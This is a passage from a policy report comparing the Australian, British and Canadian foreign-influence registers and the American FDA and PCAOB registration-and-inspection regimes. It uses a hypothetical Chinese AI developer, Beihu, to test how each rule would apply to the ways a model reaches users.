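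The exemptions cover diplomacy, legal advice, humanitarian aid, religion, the arts and, on some conditions, registered charities. The exemption most relevant to a company like Beihu covers the business activities of a government-related company's directors and employees. The scheme is a register, not a licence. The Attorney-General's Department, which runs it, tells community organisations in its guidance that registering doesn't require them to stop or change what they are doing.

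Failing to register is a crime. The maximum sentence ranges from 12 months to five years in prison, depending on what the person knew and whether they went ahead with the activity. The department can also demand documents from anyone it reasonably suspects is required to register.

Parliament added one power that has no close counterpart in FARA, the transparency notice. If the Secretary, who heads the department, is satisfied that a body or person is related to a foreign government, the Secretary can publish a notice saying so. The subject has 14 days to object and can appeal to a tribunal. After 28 days the notice becomes final unless the Secretary has revoked it. Anyone who works for the subject can learn from the notice that they may have to register. The Secretary doesn't need the subject's cooperation to publish a notice, so the department could name Beihu on its website even if Beihu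 never answered its letters.

### What the register has recorded

The scheme gave people with existing arrangements three months, until March 10, 2019, to register. The list had nine names when the deadline passed, according to SBS's *Foreign influence list registrations flop*. One was Brendan Nelson, a former Liberal minister, who declared that he sat on the advisory board of Thales Australia, the local arm of a French defence company.

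The numbers grew after that, but not by much. The Australian Parliament's *Scheme establishment and operation*, a chapter of a 2024 review by its intelligence and security committee, gives the department's figures for the first three reporting periods:

| Period | Registrations | Of which renewals | Activities | Foreign principals | Jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2018 – June 2019 | 38 | – | 144 | 70 | 26 |
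| July 2019 – June 2020 | 54 | 26 | 190 | 94 | 32 |
| July 2020 – June 2021 | 59 | 34 | 219 | 114 | 34 |

Excluding renewals, there were 28 new registrations in the second period and 25 in the third. By February 2024 the public register listed 127 registrants and 112 active foreign principals, with some duplicate entries.

The committee called these numbers very low, but relative to population they don't look low next to FARA's. The US unit expected 140 new registrants in 2019, even though the US has about thirteen times as many people as Australia and its law also covers private foreign companies. The comparison is rough because lobbying doesn't grow in proportion to population. The stronger complaint is about who didn't register.

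China has accounted for the most registered activities, followed by Japan and the United States. In the year to June 2022, China had just over 50 of more than 190 activities, Japan fewer than 20, the United States 15, and France and Kuwait 10, the Kyabram Free Press reported. Russia and Iran had few or no registrations. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister who introduced the scheme, later admitted that it targeted China, especially the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that cultivates allies abroad. Yet the register held few records of United Front activity, according to the South China Morning Post's *Not all China state activities in Australia caught despite ‘blatant’ operations*.

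The scheme collected entries of little value. Former politicians had to register activities such as appearing on the BBC, because the duty on former ministers applied even when the foreign principal was obvious. In 2019 the Attorney-General's Department wrote to LibertyWorks, the Australian host of a conservative conference with American origins, asking it to help make speakers aware of their obligations. Papers the department later released under freedom of information law show that officials briefed on the letter but declined to say whether anyone had to register. LibertyWorks challenged the scheme in the High Court and lost in 2021, though three judges commented on how broadly the Act defines acting "on behalf of" a foreign principal.

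The department had carried out more than 30 investigations and issued 24 demands for information by February 2023, but it had not referred any cases for prosecution by the time of the 2024 review.

The scheme's running cost is hard to determine because the money comes out of the department's general budget. The committee called the staffing inadequate and said the team needed investigators and people with knowledge of the relevant countries and languages. Universities told the committee that they spent time and money checking whether research projects had to be registered, and were usually advised that the projects did not. Draffen and Ng (2020) had seen such a risk early on. In a law journal comparison with FARA, they cited a description of the American law as so full of restrictions and exemptions that people struggle to tell whether it applies to them.

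### The Confucius Institute notice

The department used its first transparency notice against the Confucius Institute at the University of Sydney, one of many campus centres for Chinese language and culture backed by the Chinese government. It issued the provisional notice on February 26, 2021, and revoked it on March 26, the day it would have become final. The institute had changed its governance in the meantime, and the Acting Secretary was no longer satisfied that it met the definition of a government-related entity.

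One can read this as a success, since a notice that cost very little led an institution to change how it was run within a month. But the institute also left the list without anyone having to register on its behalf, and the public learned little about what it did. Beihu could respond the same way. If Hangzhou sold one percentage point of its 16% stake, Beihu would no longer meet the shareholding test, and officials would have to prove control another way.

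The second notice, in early 2023, named the Australian Council for the Promotion of Peaceful Reunification of China. ThePrint reported that the group had been accused of trying to influence a 2017 by-election, and that opposition politicians wanted to know why the department had taken five years to act. The council was a well-known case before the scheme existed, so officials and politicians in Canberra can't have learned much from the notice.

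### The 2024 review

The committee tabled its review in March 2024. The Australian Parliament's *Committee comment* concludes that the scheme had "failed to achieve its intended purpose" and that "mere tinkering" would not fix it. It also concludes that enforcement had focused almost entirely on China, with little success. The committee cited a review by John Garnaut, a risk adviser, which the department had commissioned in 2021. Garnaut found that journalists and parliamentary inquiries had exposed more foreign influence than the scheme had.

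The committee had two explanations. The definitions were too narrow and required evidence of control that officials struggled to get, and the department had nothing to use between a polite letter and a criminal case. Several of its 14 recommendations would matter to a foreign AI company:

- Officials should be able to trace state ownership through any number of holding companies.
- It should be enough that a foreign power has the ability to direct a company's activities, in whole or in part, instead of "total or substantial control".
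- A company should count as government-related if a foreign party has a branch inside it and the law requires the company to assist that branch.
- The business exemption should no longer cover lobbying over regulation or government tenders.
- The Secretary should be able to register people who refuse to register themselves, and to name those who don't comply.

The proposal on party branches would probably change the most. China's company law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and large private firms commonly have these organisations. Under the proposed test, Beihu and most of its Chinese competitors could become foreign principals even if the state owned no shares in them.

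The committee rejected a return to FARA's breadth because it expected a flood of registrations from ordinary businesses that would make the useful ones hard to find. It also wanted the law to keep treating all countries alike. It argued that a list of named countries would show every other state that it could operate more freely. Britain, by contrast, has since created a stricter tier for countries that ministers name.

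In its June 2024 reply, the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security report*, the government agreed that the scheme had failed. It accepted six recommendations outright, five in principle (including the new definitions) and one in part, and noted the other two. It set aside A$2.1 million for the reform.

No bill had appeared by January 2025, according to an article from The Age that opposition Senator Paterson (2025) posted on his website. The committee had recommended that the department publish only final transparency notices and give their subjects more time, but neither change was in operation in the spring of 2026. On April 30, 2026, the department issued a provisional notice against Pravfond, a Russian foundation for compatriots abroad, and listed it publicly before it was final. The notice became final 28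 days later, under the old timetable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Transparency notice issued in relation to the Foundation for the Support and* (2026).

The Attorney-General's Department did change its choice of targets. Its *Transparency Notices issued under the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme* lists four notices. The first two concerned China, the third, final in November 2025, named the Iranian broadcaster Press TV, and the fourth named Pravfond. The department therefore addressed part of the committee's complaint about Russia and Iran under existing law, which suggests that the definitions were not the only obstacle.

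### Does the scheme work without prosecutions?

The government argues that a register deters covert influence by leaving less room for it. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence service, told the committee that transparency measures make it harder for foreign powers to work through proxies and can show where foreign governments are concentrating their efforts. On this view, the register can be useful even if nobody stands trial, because agents who declare a client give officials useful information and those who hide one risk prison.

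That could be true, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. China-linked registrations fell from 55 to 37 in 2023–24, according to the same article from The Age. The drop could mean that the scheme deterred some Chinese influence work, that agents noticed nobody was prosecuted and stopped filing, or that there was less to declare that year.

Better evidence would come from outside the register. If the scheme is deterring foreign influence, some lobbyists should be turning down government-linked clients or ending contracts because of it, and the department could ask them. The Confucius Institute's change of governance is the clearest published example, but it is only one case. If the scheme is also informing people, officials and journalists should be able to name connections they first learned of from the register. Garnaut's finding is evidence against this. The department could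 also publish the share of foreign influence cases uncovered each year by reporters and ASIO that were already on the register. A rising share would be a good sign. ASIO may hold evidence of this kind that it can't release.

Such figures would naturally belong in the annual reports. By law, these are due as soon as practicable after each financial year, but the dates in the Attorney-General's Department's *Reports on the Operation of the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme* show that each came out roughly five to nine months after the year it covers. With that delay, a foreign AI developer could release a model and its successor before the public saw the figures.

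### Beihu in Australia

If Beihu is private and free of state control, the scheme doesn't apply to it. Beihu could pay a Canberra firm to fight a ban on Chinese models, and the firm would at most appear on the government's general register of lobbyists.

With Hangzhou's 16% stake, the same firm would have to register. Its public entry would name Beihu and describe the lobbying but include nothing about the model. None of the four routes would produce an entry through ordinary business. As under FARA, people who use Beihu's app or download its weights are not acting for Beihu. A Sydney data centre that hosts the model, or a Melbourne software company that builds a product on it, might have a contract with Beihu, but neither is trying to influence the federal government. An employee who pitched the model to a federal agency would probably fall under the business exemption, although the committee's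 proposal on tenders would change that.

The one exception, at least on paper, would arise if Beijing told Beihu to slant the model's answers about an Australian election. The Act covers people outside Australia and material in any form, so Beihu's app might count as political communication on behalf of a foreign government. The slant would also be in the downloaded weights and in the copy on the Sydney host's servers. But the host would have no duty to register if it knew nothing about the slant, because the Act requires both sides to have known or expected that the political activity might happen. Investigators would also need proof of an instruction given in China.

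If Australia dropped the limit to government-related principals, the scheme would resemble FARA. It would record Beihu's lobbyists regardless of who owned the company, but it would still miss Beihu's sales. If Australia instead dropped the limit to political activity, the scheme could record sales by state-linked developers but not by private ones, whose models can be just as capable and spread just as widely.

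A transparency notice might be more useful here than the register. Australians could learn from it that Beihu has ties to the Chinese government, however they access its model. But a customer of the Melbourne company could act on this information only if she knew the product ran on Beihu's model.

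## The British and Canadian registers

Britain requires people to register ordinary business in the country if Russia or Iran directs it. Neither American nor Australian law requires this for any state. The British rule is part of the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS), which came into force on July 1, 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. The final scheme added a stricter tier for states that ministers name, though observers had at first expected a version of the American or Australian law, according to Covington's *UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme Launches on 1 July 2025* (2025). Canada opened a register in August 2026 that, like Australia's, treats all countries alike.

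### The two British tiers

The political tier applies to every country except the Republic of Ireland. People must register if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics, for instance by lobbying MPs or election candidates. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) also lists public communications, and money, goods or services provided to sway a political matter. The maximum sentence for failing to register is two years in prison.

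The British term "foreign power" is narrower than FARA's "foreign principal". It covers heads of state, governments and their agencies, regional and local authorities, and governing parties, but not companies, even state-owned ones. If Beihu hired a London firm to fight a ban on Chinese models, nobody would have to register unless Chinese officials had told Beihu to run the campaign. Hangzhou's 16% stake, which would make Beihu a foreign principal in Australia, wouldn't change that.

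The enhanced tier applies only to states and state-controlled bodies that the Home Secretary lists with Parliament's approval. A listing must be "reasonably necessary to protect the safety or interests of the UK". Unless ministers narrow the listing, it covers anything a person does in Britain at the listed state's direction, including commerce and research. In one Home Office example, a printing firm must register because a consulate ordered tourist leaflets from it. In another, an airline must register because a country's aviation authority asked it for more flights and offered better landing slots in return. The maximum sentence in this tier is five years.

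Russia and Iran were the only states on the list when the scheme began, and the Home Office's *Guide for those registering with FIRS* still named only those two in late July 2026. There was no sign of an addition by early December. Neither country has a developer that competes with Moonshot or Z.ai, so the one part of British registration law that could cover sales of a foreign model doesn't yet apply to any leading one.

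### Beihu in the enhanced tier

Suppose Parliament approved a listing of the whole Chinese state for all activities, as it did for Russia and Iran, and Beihu then started selling API access in Britain. Beihu would have to register only if a Chinese authority had directed it to sell that access.

The Home Office defines a direction as an order or instruction that someone is obliged or compelled to follow, formally or informally. A request can also count if it comes with a reward or a threat, or if it comes from someone with authority over the company. A dinner between Beihu's founder and a minister does not require registration if they agree on nothing.

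State funding alone does not count as a direction. Beihu would have to register if Zhejiang province gave it a grant that required it to sign up British universities, but not if the grant was for building better models and left Beihu to decide how to spend the money.

Party influence works in a similar way. The Chinese Communist Party would count as a foreign power because it governs the country, so an order from the Party would be a direction. But the state must actually use its power. A Party branch inside Beihu would not be enough, and neither would a law that let the state give orders to any Chinese company. The Australian committee wanted the opposite rule, under which the ability to direct a company would suffice.

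The Home Office gives the example of a state-owned telecoms manufacturer with ten directors, two of whom work for the governing party and can override the others. These two steer the company into a partnership with a British cable installer because the party hopes this will help its own country's businesses win infrastructure work later. The manufacturer must register, but would not have to if the board had acted only in the company's commercial interest and the state had given no explicit direction.

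In another example, closer to Beihu's business, a government tells an electric car company it owns to prioritise the British market, and the company signs up a British dealership. The car company must register. The dealership can carry on as normal, even though it knows who owns the manufacturer, because it has no information that the state gave an instruction. A cloud firm in Slough that agreed to resell Beihu's model would be in the same position as the dealership.

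Ministers could also list Beihu by name, provided the Chinese state controlled it. Beihu would then have to register before it did anything in Britain, whether or not anyone in Beijing had told it to. Firms that acted on Beihu's instructions would have to register as well. This is how the two kinds of listing would probably apply to the four routes:

| Route | China listed, and Beijing tells Beihu to win British users | Beihu itself listed |
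| --- | --- | --- |
| Beihu's own app or API | Beihu registers | Beihu registers |
| Downloaded weights | Beihu may have to register their publication; users do not register | The same |
| Cloud host | Beihu registers any deal with the host | The host also registers if a contract obliges it to offer the model |
| Product built on the model | Beihu registers any deal with the maker | The maker also registers if Beihu directs its work |

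If the Slough firm only downloaded the weights, it would have no arrangement with anyone in China and would not have to register in either case. An ordinary API customer would probably not have to register, because buying a service from Beihu is different from acting on its orders.

It is harder to say whether Beihu would have to register the publication of its weights. The scheme can cover an activity that starts abroad and has an effect in Britain, such as a social media post aimed at British users, but Beihu would be publishing for the whole world. The Home Office also treats a broad instruction as registrable if carrying it out inevitably involves activity in Britain. An order to make Beihu's model the world standard might meet that test, but an order only to publish the weights might not.

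### What Beihu would have to file

Beihu would have ten days from the date of the agreement to file, and would have to do so before any work under it began. The form asks for:

- the nature and form of the arrangement
- the foreign power or listed entity that gave the direction
- the activities, with their purpose and the outcomes sought
- start and end dates
- who will carry out the activities
- the registrant's address and contact details

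An honest entry might show that a ministry in Beijing wanted fifty British universities to use Beihu's model by 2028. British officials would want to know that, and neither FARA nor the Australian scheme would normally record it for a commercial product. But the basic form has no questions about training data, safety tests or the number of users. Beihu would have to report a material change within 14 days, though repeating the same activity for the same purpose doesn't count as one, so it could probably replace its model with a much more capable successor without updating the entry.

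Registrations take effect on submission, without official approval. Officials can demand more information by sending an information notice, and it is a crime to ignore the notice or give false information. Failing to register is a crime only if the person knew, or should have known, that the arrangement had to be registered. To prosecute Beihu, the government would need evidence of an instruction given in China, as Australia would in the case of a slanted model.

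Two of the exemptions would leave gaps. Nobody has to register an arrangement to which a British public body is a party, so even if Beihu were listed, its deal with a government department would not appear on the register. Foreign powers also don't have to register their own activities if they are open about who they are, so a Chinese ministry could offer Britons a model under its own name without filing anything.

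### What the British register shows so far

The first four public entries involved Congo and Bosnia, according to *Britain Fails to Protect Its Own Citizens* by the Investigative Project on Terrorism, an American advocacy group that considers the scheme a failure. There were 11 entries by March 5, 2026, according to a written answer from Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). The Home Office's *Impact assessment* had assumed that the total might fall between Australia's and America's. Even Australia's scheme recorded 38 registrations in its first seven months.

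The comparison is unfair to Britain in one respect, because most of the enhanced tier is secret. The Home Office publishes an entry from that tier only if it concerns political influence, and it may withhold even those for safety reasons or because publication might prejudice commercial interests (Home Office, 2025). When an MP asked in March 2026 how many people had registered in the enhanced tier, Jarvis replied that giving a number could reveal information the government didn't intend to publish (Parallel Parliament). Iran's absence from the public list therefore doesn't show that nobody has registered an arrangement with Iran.

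Ministers have been just as reserved about enforcement. Parallel Parliament shows that Jarvis declined to provide a "running commentary" on breaches in January 2026 and gave no figure for prosecutions in an April reply. Both times he pointed to a forthcoming annual report. In *Follow-up on FIRS Data Publication* (2026), a letter to a fellow peer, Home Office minister Hanson promised that the report would give the number of registrations, information notices, charges and convictions. The report was due as soon as practicable after June 30, 2026. A search in early December did not find it, though it could have missed a recent publication. In *Revving up after Rycroft*, the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption wants an official review of lobbying rules to consider stronger enforcement, which the Rycroft Review had raised earlier in 2026.

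McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly all of an AI developer's filing private. A company would probably be franker with officials than with its competitors, but confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from judging whether a register works. After 17 months of the British scheme, they can't tell whether its enhanced tier contains hundreds of entries or none.

### The dispute over listing China

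The argument over China predates the scheme. On launch day, July 1, 2025, the Liberal Democrats complained in *FIRS scheme has a “China-shaped hole”, say Lib Dems* (2025) that the government had given no reason for leaving China out, even though it posed threats similar to those from Russia and Iran. Their foreign affairs spokesman, Calum Miller, said the decision sent a terrible signal to Hong Kongers and Chinese activists living in Britain.

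The government has never said that China fails the legal test. In October 2025 Jarvis said it had made "no decision" (Parallel Parliament). In April 2026 he said there was still no final decision and called FIRS a relatively new tool from which the government wanted "the maximum operational capability" (Parallel Parliament). A peer asked again in May 2026, after the convictions of Chung Biu Yuen and Chi Leung Wai, whom prosecutors had accused of helping Hong Kong's intelligence service. The reply began by restating the legal test (Parallel Parliament).

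That case can support either side. Prosecutors won it without a listing, using other parts of the National Security Act that apply to every country. By April 2025 they had already used those parts to bring six charges against people accused of working for foreign states, according to Jarvis's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025). But a listing would give them a simpler charge, because they would have to prove that someone had an unregistered arrangement with a Chinese authority without also proving that the work helped an intelligence service or harmed Britain.

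The main argument against listing China is probably economic, although ministers have avoided making it openly. Trade between the two countries is worth £140 billion a year, about 7% of Britain's total, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). The committee of MPs says the government resumed close contact with Beijing, including the first visit by a prime minister in eight years, without finishing its audit of the relationship or publishing a strategy. The committee wants ministers to decide which parts of the economy should be off limits to China and which should be open.

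The direct burden on trade might be smaller than the £140 billion suggests, since a Chinese company that sells to Britain on its own initiative has nothing to register. The burden would come from uncertainty, because a British firm would have to ask whether its Chinese partner was acting on state orders, and might face prosecution if it should have known the answer. The Home Office assumed that even under the existing scheme many businesses would have to study the rules just to confirm that they were exempt, and far more would have to if China were on the list.

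The law would also allow a partial listing. Ministers could name a single ministry or state-controlled company, or limit the activities covered. One of the Home Office's examples is a listing of a state-owned company where the relevant activity is involvement in developing British infrastructure. Ministers could in principle list the Chinese state for AI services alone. That would leave most trade unaffected, but Beijing would still see it as an accusation, and a private developer acting on its own initiative would not have to register anything.

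An article in UnHerd, an online magazine, argued that Britain should list both China and the United States because great powers now compete for influence over it. The government is very unlikely to list the United States, its closest ally. But the legal test refers to Britain's "safety or interests" and does not mention hostility, so a minister would need a principle for treating one powerful state differently from another.

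### Canada's new register

Canada's Parliament passed the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024, but registration did not open until August 4, 2026, more than two years later. In February 2026, when the government nominated Anton Boegman as the commissioner who would run the registry, Boynton (2026) called it "long-delayed" in *Foreign influence registry will make bad actors ‘think twice,’ nominee says*. The cabinet made the necessary rules on June 22, and the Canada Gazette published them as the *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (2026).

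The Act covers anyone who has an arrangement with a foreign principal to influence a political or governmental process in Canada. Foreign principals include foreign states and companies that a state controls or substantially owns. People have 14 days to register a new arrangement. People with older arrangements had until October 3 to register them, according to the Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance*. Governments acting within their official mandates are exempt.

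The rule is broad enough that the government warns a published media interview with a foreign principal may need registration. The commissioner's office has tried to reassure people that some things don't count as an arrangement on their own, including a meeting, shared political views and a cultural exchange, according to McLennan Ross' *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect*, a law firm's summary. The form takes 20 to 40 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *How to register*, and requires details of the foreign principal, the arrangement and everyone who carries out the influence work.

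The commissioner can impose financial penalties without going to court, a power that Australia's officials lack. For serious violations, Canadian courts can impose fines of up to C$5 million and prison sentences of up to five years. The Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities* publishes entries after officials have reviewed and validated them, and shows what action the commissioner has taken against violators. The register has been open for only four months, which is too short to judge how these powers work in practice.

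If Beihu is private, its lobbyists in Ottawa probably don't have to register under the Act. If the Chinese state controls it, they must register, and a consultant who helps it pitch its model to a federal ministry probably must too, because the Act treats the award of a contract as a governmental process. The American FARA Unit exempted similar work for an arms maker. The Canadian register would not show sales to anyone else in Canada, whichever of the four routes the model took.

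### All countries or a named few

A register that treats all countries alike collects many entries for friendly ones, as FARA has for Japan and Australia's scheme has for the United States. Officials spend time processing each entry and learn little from it about hostile states. Britain's political tier, though, received only 11 public entries in eight months. The bigger problem with neutral registers seems to be that the people they were meant for don't register, as Australia's low numbers suggest.

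Neutrality has a practical benefit, because Canada can require a lobbyist for a Chinese state company to register without its cabinet declaring China a threat. The British government, which wants to trade with China, must go to Parliament and name it before the enhanced tier applies, and so far it has preferred to wait. The American states that list adversaries had an easier decision because they don't conduct foreign policy. A short list may also reassure the countries left off it, as the Australian committee feared. For example, a Chinese official who wants to direct a company's work in Britain can see that the enhanced tier doesn't yet apply.

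A government could avoid much of this dilemma for frontier AI, because few companies make frontier systems and a list of all of them, including Chinese ones, would still be short. Officials could register every developer above a set level of capability or computing power, whatever its nationality, without having to manage too many entries or name an adversary. They could then ask every developer the most useful question on the British form, which is whether a government directed the release of the model and for what purpose.

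## Registration backed by inspection of foreign drug factories and Chinese auditors

If officials asked Beihu whether Beijing had directed the release of a model, they would also need a way to check the answer. Two American regulators have years of experience with this problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) registers foreign drug and medical-device factories, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Foreign factories and auditors register because they would otherwise lose their American business, and inspectors then visit some of them.

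### Drug factories abroad

Foreign drug factories could once choose whether to register with the FDA, but they had to list the products they sold in the United States. Some found this confusing and failed to list their products. According to the FDA, missing registrations sometimes made it hard to trace an imported product to its source. Congress made registration compulsory in 1997, and the FDA's *Foreign Establishment Registration and Listing* (2001) added this requirement to the rules for drugs and devices.

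An American drug factory must register within five days of starting production, but a foreign one must register before anyone imports a drug made there. The foreign factory must also renew its registration every year, list its products, and name an official contact and a single agent in the United States. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules, the agent passes on the FDA's messages, answers questions about the imported drugs and helps to schedule inspections. If the FDA can't reach the factory quickly, it can give documents to the agent, with the same legal effect as giving them to the factory. Some AI laws now require foreign developers to name a similar representative.

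Registration doesn't mean that the FDA has approved the factory or its drugs. The FDA can still refuse a shipment at the border for a false or misleading label alone, according to Pharma Now's *FDA Reaffirms Import Requirements* (2026), a trade-press summary of guidance from that June. The guidance also treats active ingredients as drugs, so a Chinese plant that makes only the ingredient must meet American manufacturing standards, even if an American company makes the tablets in the United States.

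Beihu's model is something like an ingredient in the Denver company's claims software. A rule modelled on the FDA's would require Beihu to register, even though insurers see only the Denver brand. Beihu might also have to name its American importers, as foreign drug factories do.

The comparison is harder to apply to the place of production. The FDA registers sites, which can be awkward even for drugs. FDA's *Drug Establishment Registration and Drug Listing Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, would let a company register several drug-making locations as one establishment. Beihu may train a model in Hangzhou, but the copy that answers the student in Ohio can run in Virginia on a machine Beihu doesn't know about.

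### Too few inspectors

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that the FDA didn't know how many foreign drug factories it should be inspecting. The count was about 3,000 in the registration database but about 6,800 in import records. The FDA did not routinely check whether a registered factory made anything for the American market. At its rate of inspection, it would have needed more than 13 years to visit each foreign factory once. By 2016 it had a catalogue of about 3,000 foreign sites but no record of ever inspecting around a third of them, down from almost two-thirds in 2010.

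The quality of the visits was also a problem. Inspectors almost always arrived unannounced at American factories, but the FDA generally gave foreign ones notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. GAO's testimony to Congress, *Drug Safety*, warned that a factory could use that time to fix problems, so inspectors might not see how it normally ran. Inspectors also relied on translators supplied by the factory, and some doubted the accuracy of what they were told.

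In January 2022 GAO recommended that the FDA design better trials of unannounced visits and independent translation, and plan how to recruit enough inspectors. Three years later the FDA was still evaluating interim results from the unannounced visits, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits.

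According to DCAT's *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*, a trade association's summary of GAO's figures, vacancies in the FDA's general pool of inspectors rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024, while its dedicated foreign team went from 10 of 20 posts filled to 18 of 21. According to GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety*, new inspectors can take two to three years to train fully, and the FDA has carried out fewer inspections in recent years. In March 2026 the FDA told GAO that it was hiring and looking for ways to lighten inspectors' workloads, but GAO was still waiting for a plan to keep inspectors from leaving.

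Officials could in principle visit every frontier developer, since there are so few. But they might find it harder than the FDA does to hire inspectors, because people who understand how a frontier model is trained can earn a great deal at the companies they would inspect.

Even a factory that the FDA has never visited has given the agency its name, its address and a list of its products. Its owners also know that an inspector may come and that the FDA can stop their goods at the port. Those risks probably make most factories register, though GAO's findings show that some entries are still inaccurate.

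### Auditors on the register but out of reach

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the auditors of public companies. Congress included foreign auditors because exempting them would have left a large loophole. The board now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

For years the PCAOB could not inspect audit firms in China. The law firm Clifford Chance (2022) describes how the dispute began. In 2009 China's securities regulator issued a rule that barred foreign regulators from inspecting Chinese audit firms without its approval, and barred anyone from sending abroad audit papers that contained state secrets. In 2010 the PCAOB asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the four biggest accounting networks, and the Chinese authorities refused. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock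 market, charged the affiliates with failing to produce documents. The affiliates settled, but the PCAOB still had no regular access.

China also wrote such restrictions into its statutes. Article 177 of the securities law, as translated in China Daily's *Securities Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), forbids foreign regulators to gather evidence directly in China. It also forbids anyone to give them documents about securities business without official consent. A broader rule, Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, puts the maximum penalties at 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence for an organisation, and 500,000 yuan for the people responsible.

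The firms nevertheless stayed on the American register. In December 2021 the PCAOB named 15 registered firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that it could not fully inspect. Over 13 months these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies with a combined value of about $1.9 trillion, according to Goodwin's *SEC and PCAOB Prepare to Implement the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2021). American investors could look up who had audited those companies, but the PCAOB could not tell them whether the firms had audited them properly.

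### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 put the penalty on the auditors' clients. If the PCAOB determined for three years in a row, counting from 2021, that foreign authorities were blocking full inspections, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. A company such as Alibaba could lose its New York listing because the Chinese government would not let American inspectors see its auditor's papers.

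In August 2022, eight months after the first determination, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB (2022) sets out its conditions for complete access:

- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff see complete audit papers and can keep the information they need.
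- They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audit.

The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected four audits at KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They also added audits after the firms disclosed new information, and requested documents in two batches to see whether both would arrive on time, which they did. On December 15 the board withdrew its 2021 determinations, and later that month Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

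The PCAOB credits the Act with securing China's agreement to inspections. It has an interest in saying so, but the dates support the claim. Charges and more than a decade of negotiation had failed, and China agreed within two years of the law's passage, before any trading ban could take effect. China didn't have to repeal Article 177, because the article allows disclosure with official consent. The prospect of losing the listings apparently persuaded officials to give that consent.

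### What the inspectors found

The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. By the PCAOB's definition, the auditor in each of these cases had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. The accounts themselves were not necessarily wrong. The inspectors had chosen audits partly for their risk, so the rate for all Chinese audits may be lower. The board said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results.

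These firms had registered with the PCAOB before the inspections, but registration had not revealed their audit deficiencies. Inspectors found the deficiencies because they could choose the files, read them in full and question the staff.

Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, stressed that the December 2022 decision concerned access, not audit quality. Quality seems to have remained a problem. In a 2025 PCAOB speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, board member George Botic said that inspectors were in their fourth year of work in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm inspected. He hoped that the oversight would improve audits over time. He cited a 2016 study in which Phillip Lamoreaux found that inspection access was associated with better audits, even in countries with a strong local regulator.

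The PCAOB can also act on what it finds. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025). *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms at once, the largest mass revocation in its history. An auditor that loses its registration can no longer audit companies listed in the United States, so the board can penalize a firm without having to collect a fine in China.

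### Access in 2026

PCAOB inspections in China were continuing in October 2026, when Demetrios Logothetis, the board's new chairman, spent four days there. He met the head of the securities regulator in Beijing and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai. In 2022 the inspectors had done their fieldwork in Hong Kong. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) called the trip the first visit to China by the head of the board.

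American officials are less sure than they were in 2022 that the access is complete. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would examine whether the access was "robust". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. The board can issue a new determination at any time if it finds that China is obstructing it, which would start the count towards a trading ban.

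A Chinese company can also avoid the Chinese auditors that the agreement covers. About 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States in 2025 by the time of Botic's speech, and most of them used auditors based elsewhere. This may be innocent, since the PCAOB can also inspect an auditor in New York or Singapore. But an auditor in New York needs someone to do the work in China. In December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a registered American audit firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm based in China that did part of the work. Beihu could similarly reach American customers through intermediaries.

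### What Beihu would lose by refusing

Beihu might need the American market less than a drug factory or a listed company does. Its losses would depend on how its model reached its users:

| Route | What Beihu would lose if the US shut out its model |
| --- | --- |
| Beihu's own app or API | Its American subscriptions and API fees |
| Downloaded weights | No sales revenue, if the weights are free |
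| Cloud host | Any fee in its contract with the host, and nothing if the host took free weights from a public site |
| Product built on the model | API fees if the product calls Beihu's servers, and otherwise usually nothing |

If Beihu earned most of its money in China and gave its weights away, it would lose some influence and perhaps some future customers under an American ban. It might still register if it hoped to sell to large American companies, whose lawyers would want it to be registered. But it would have much less reason to let inspectors into its offices than a company with billions of dollars in shares trading in New York has.

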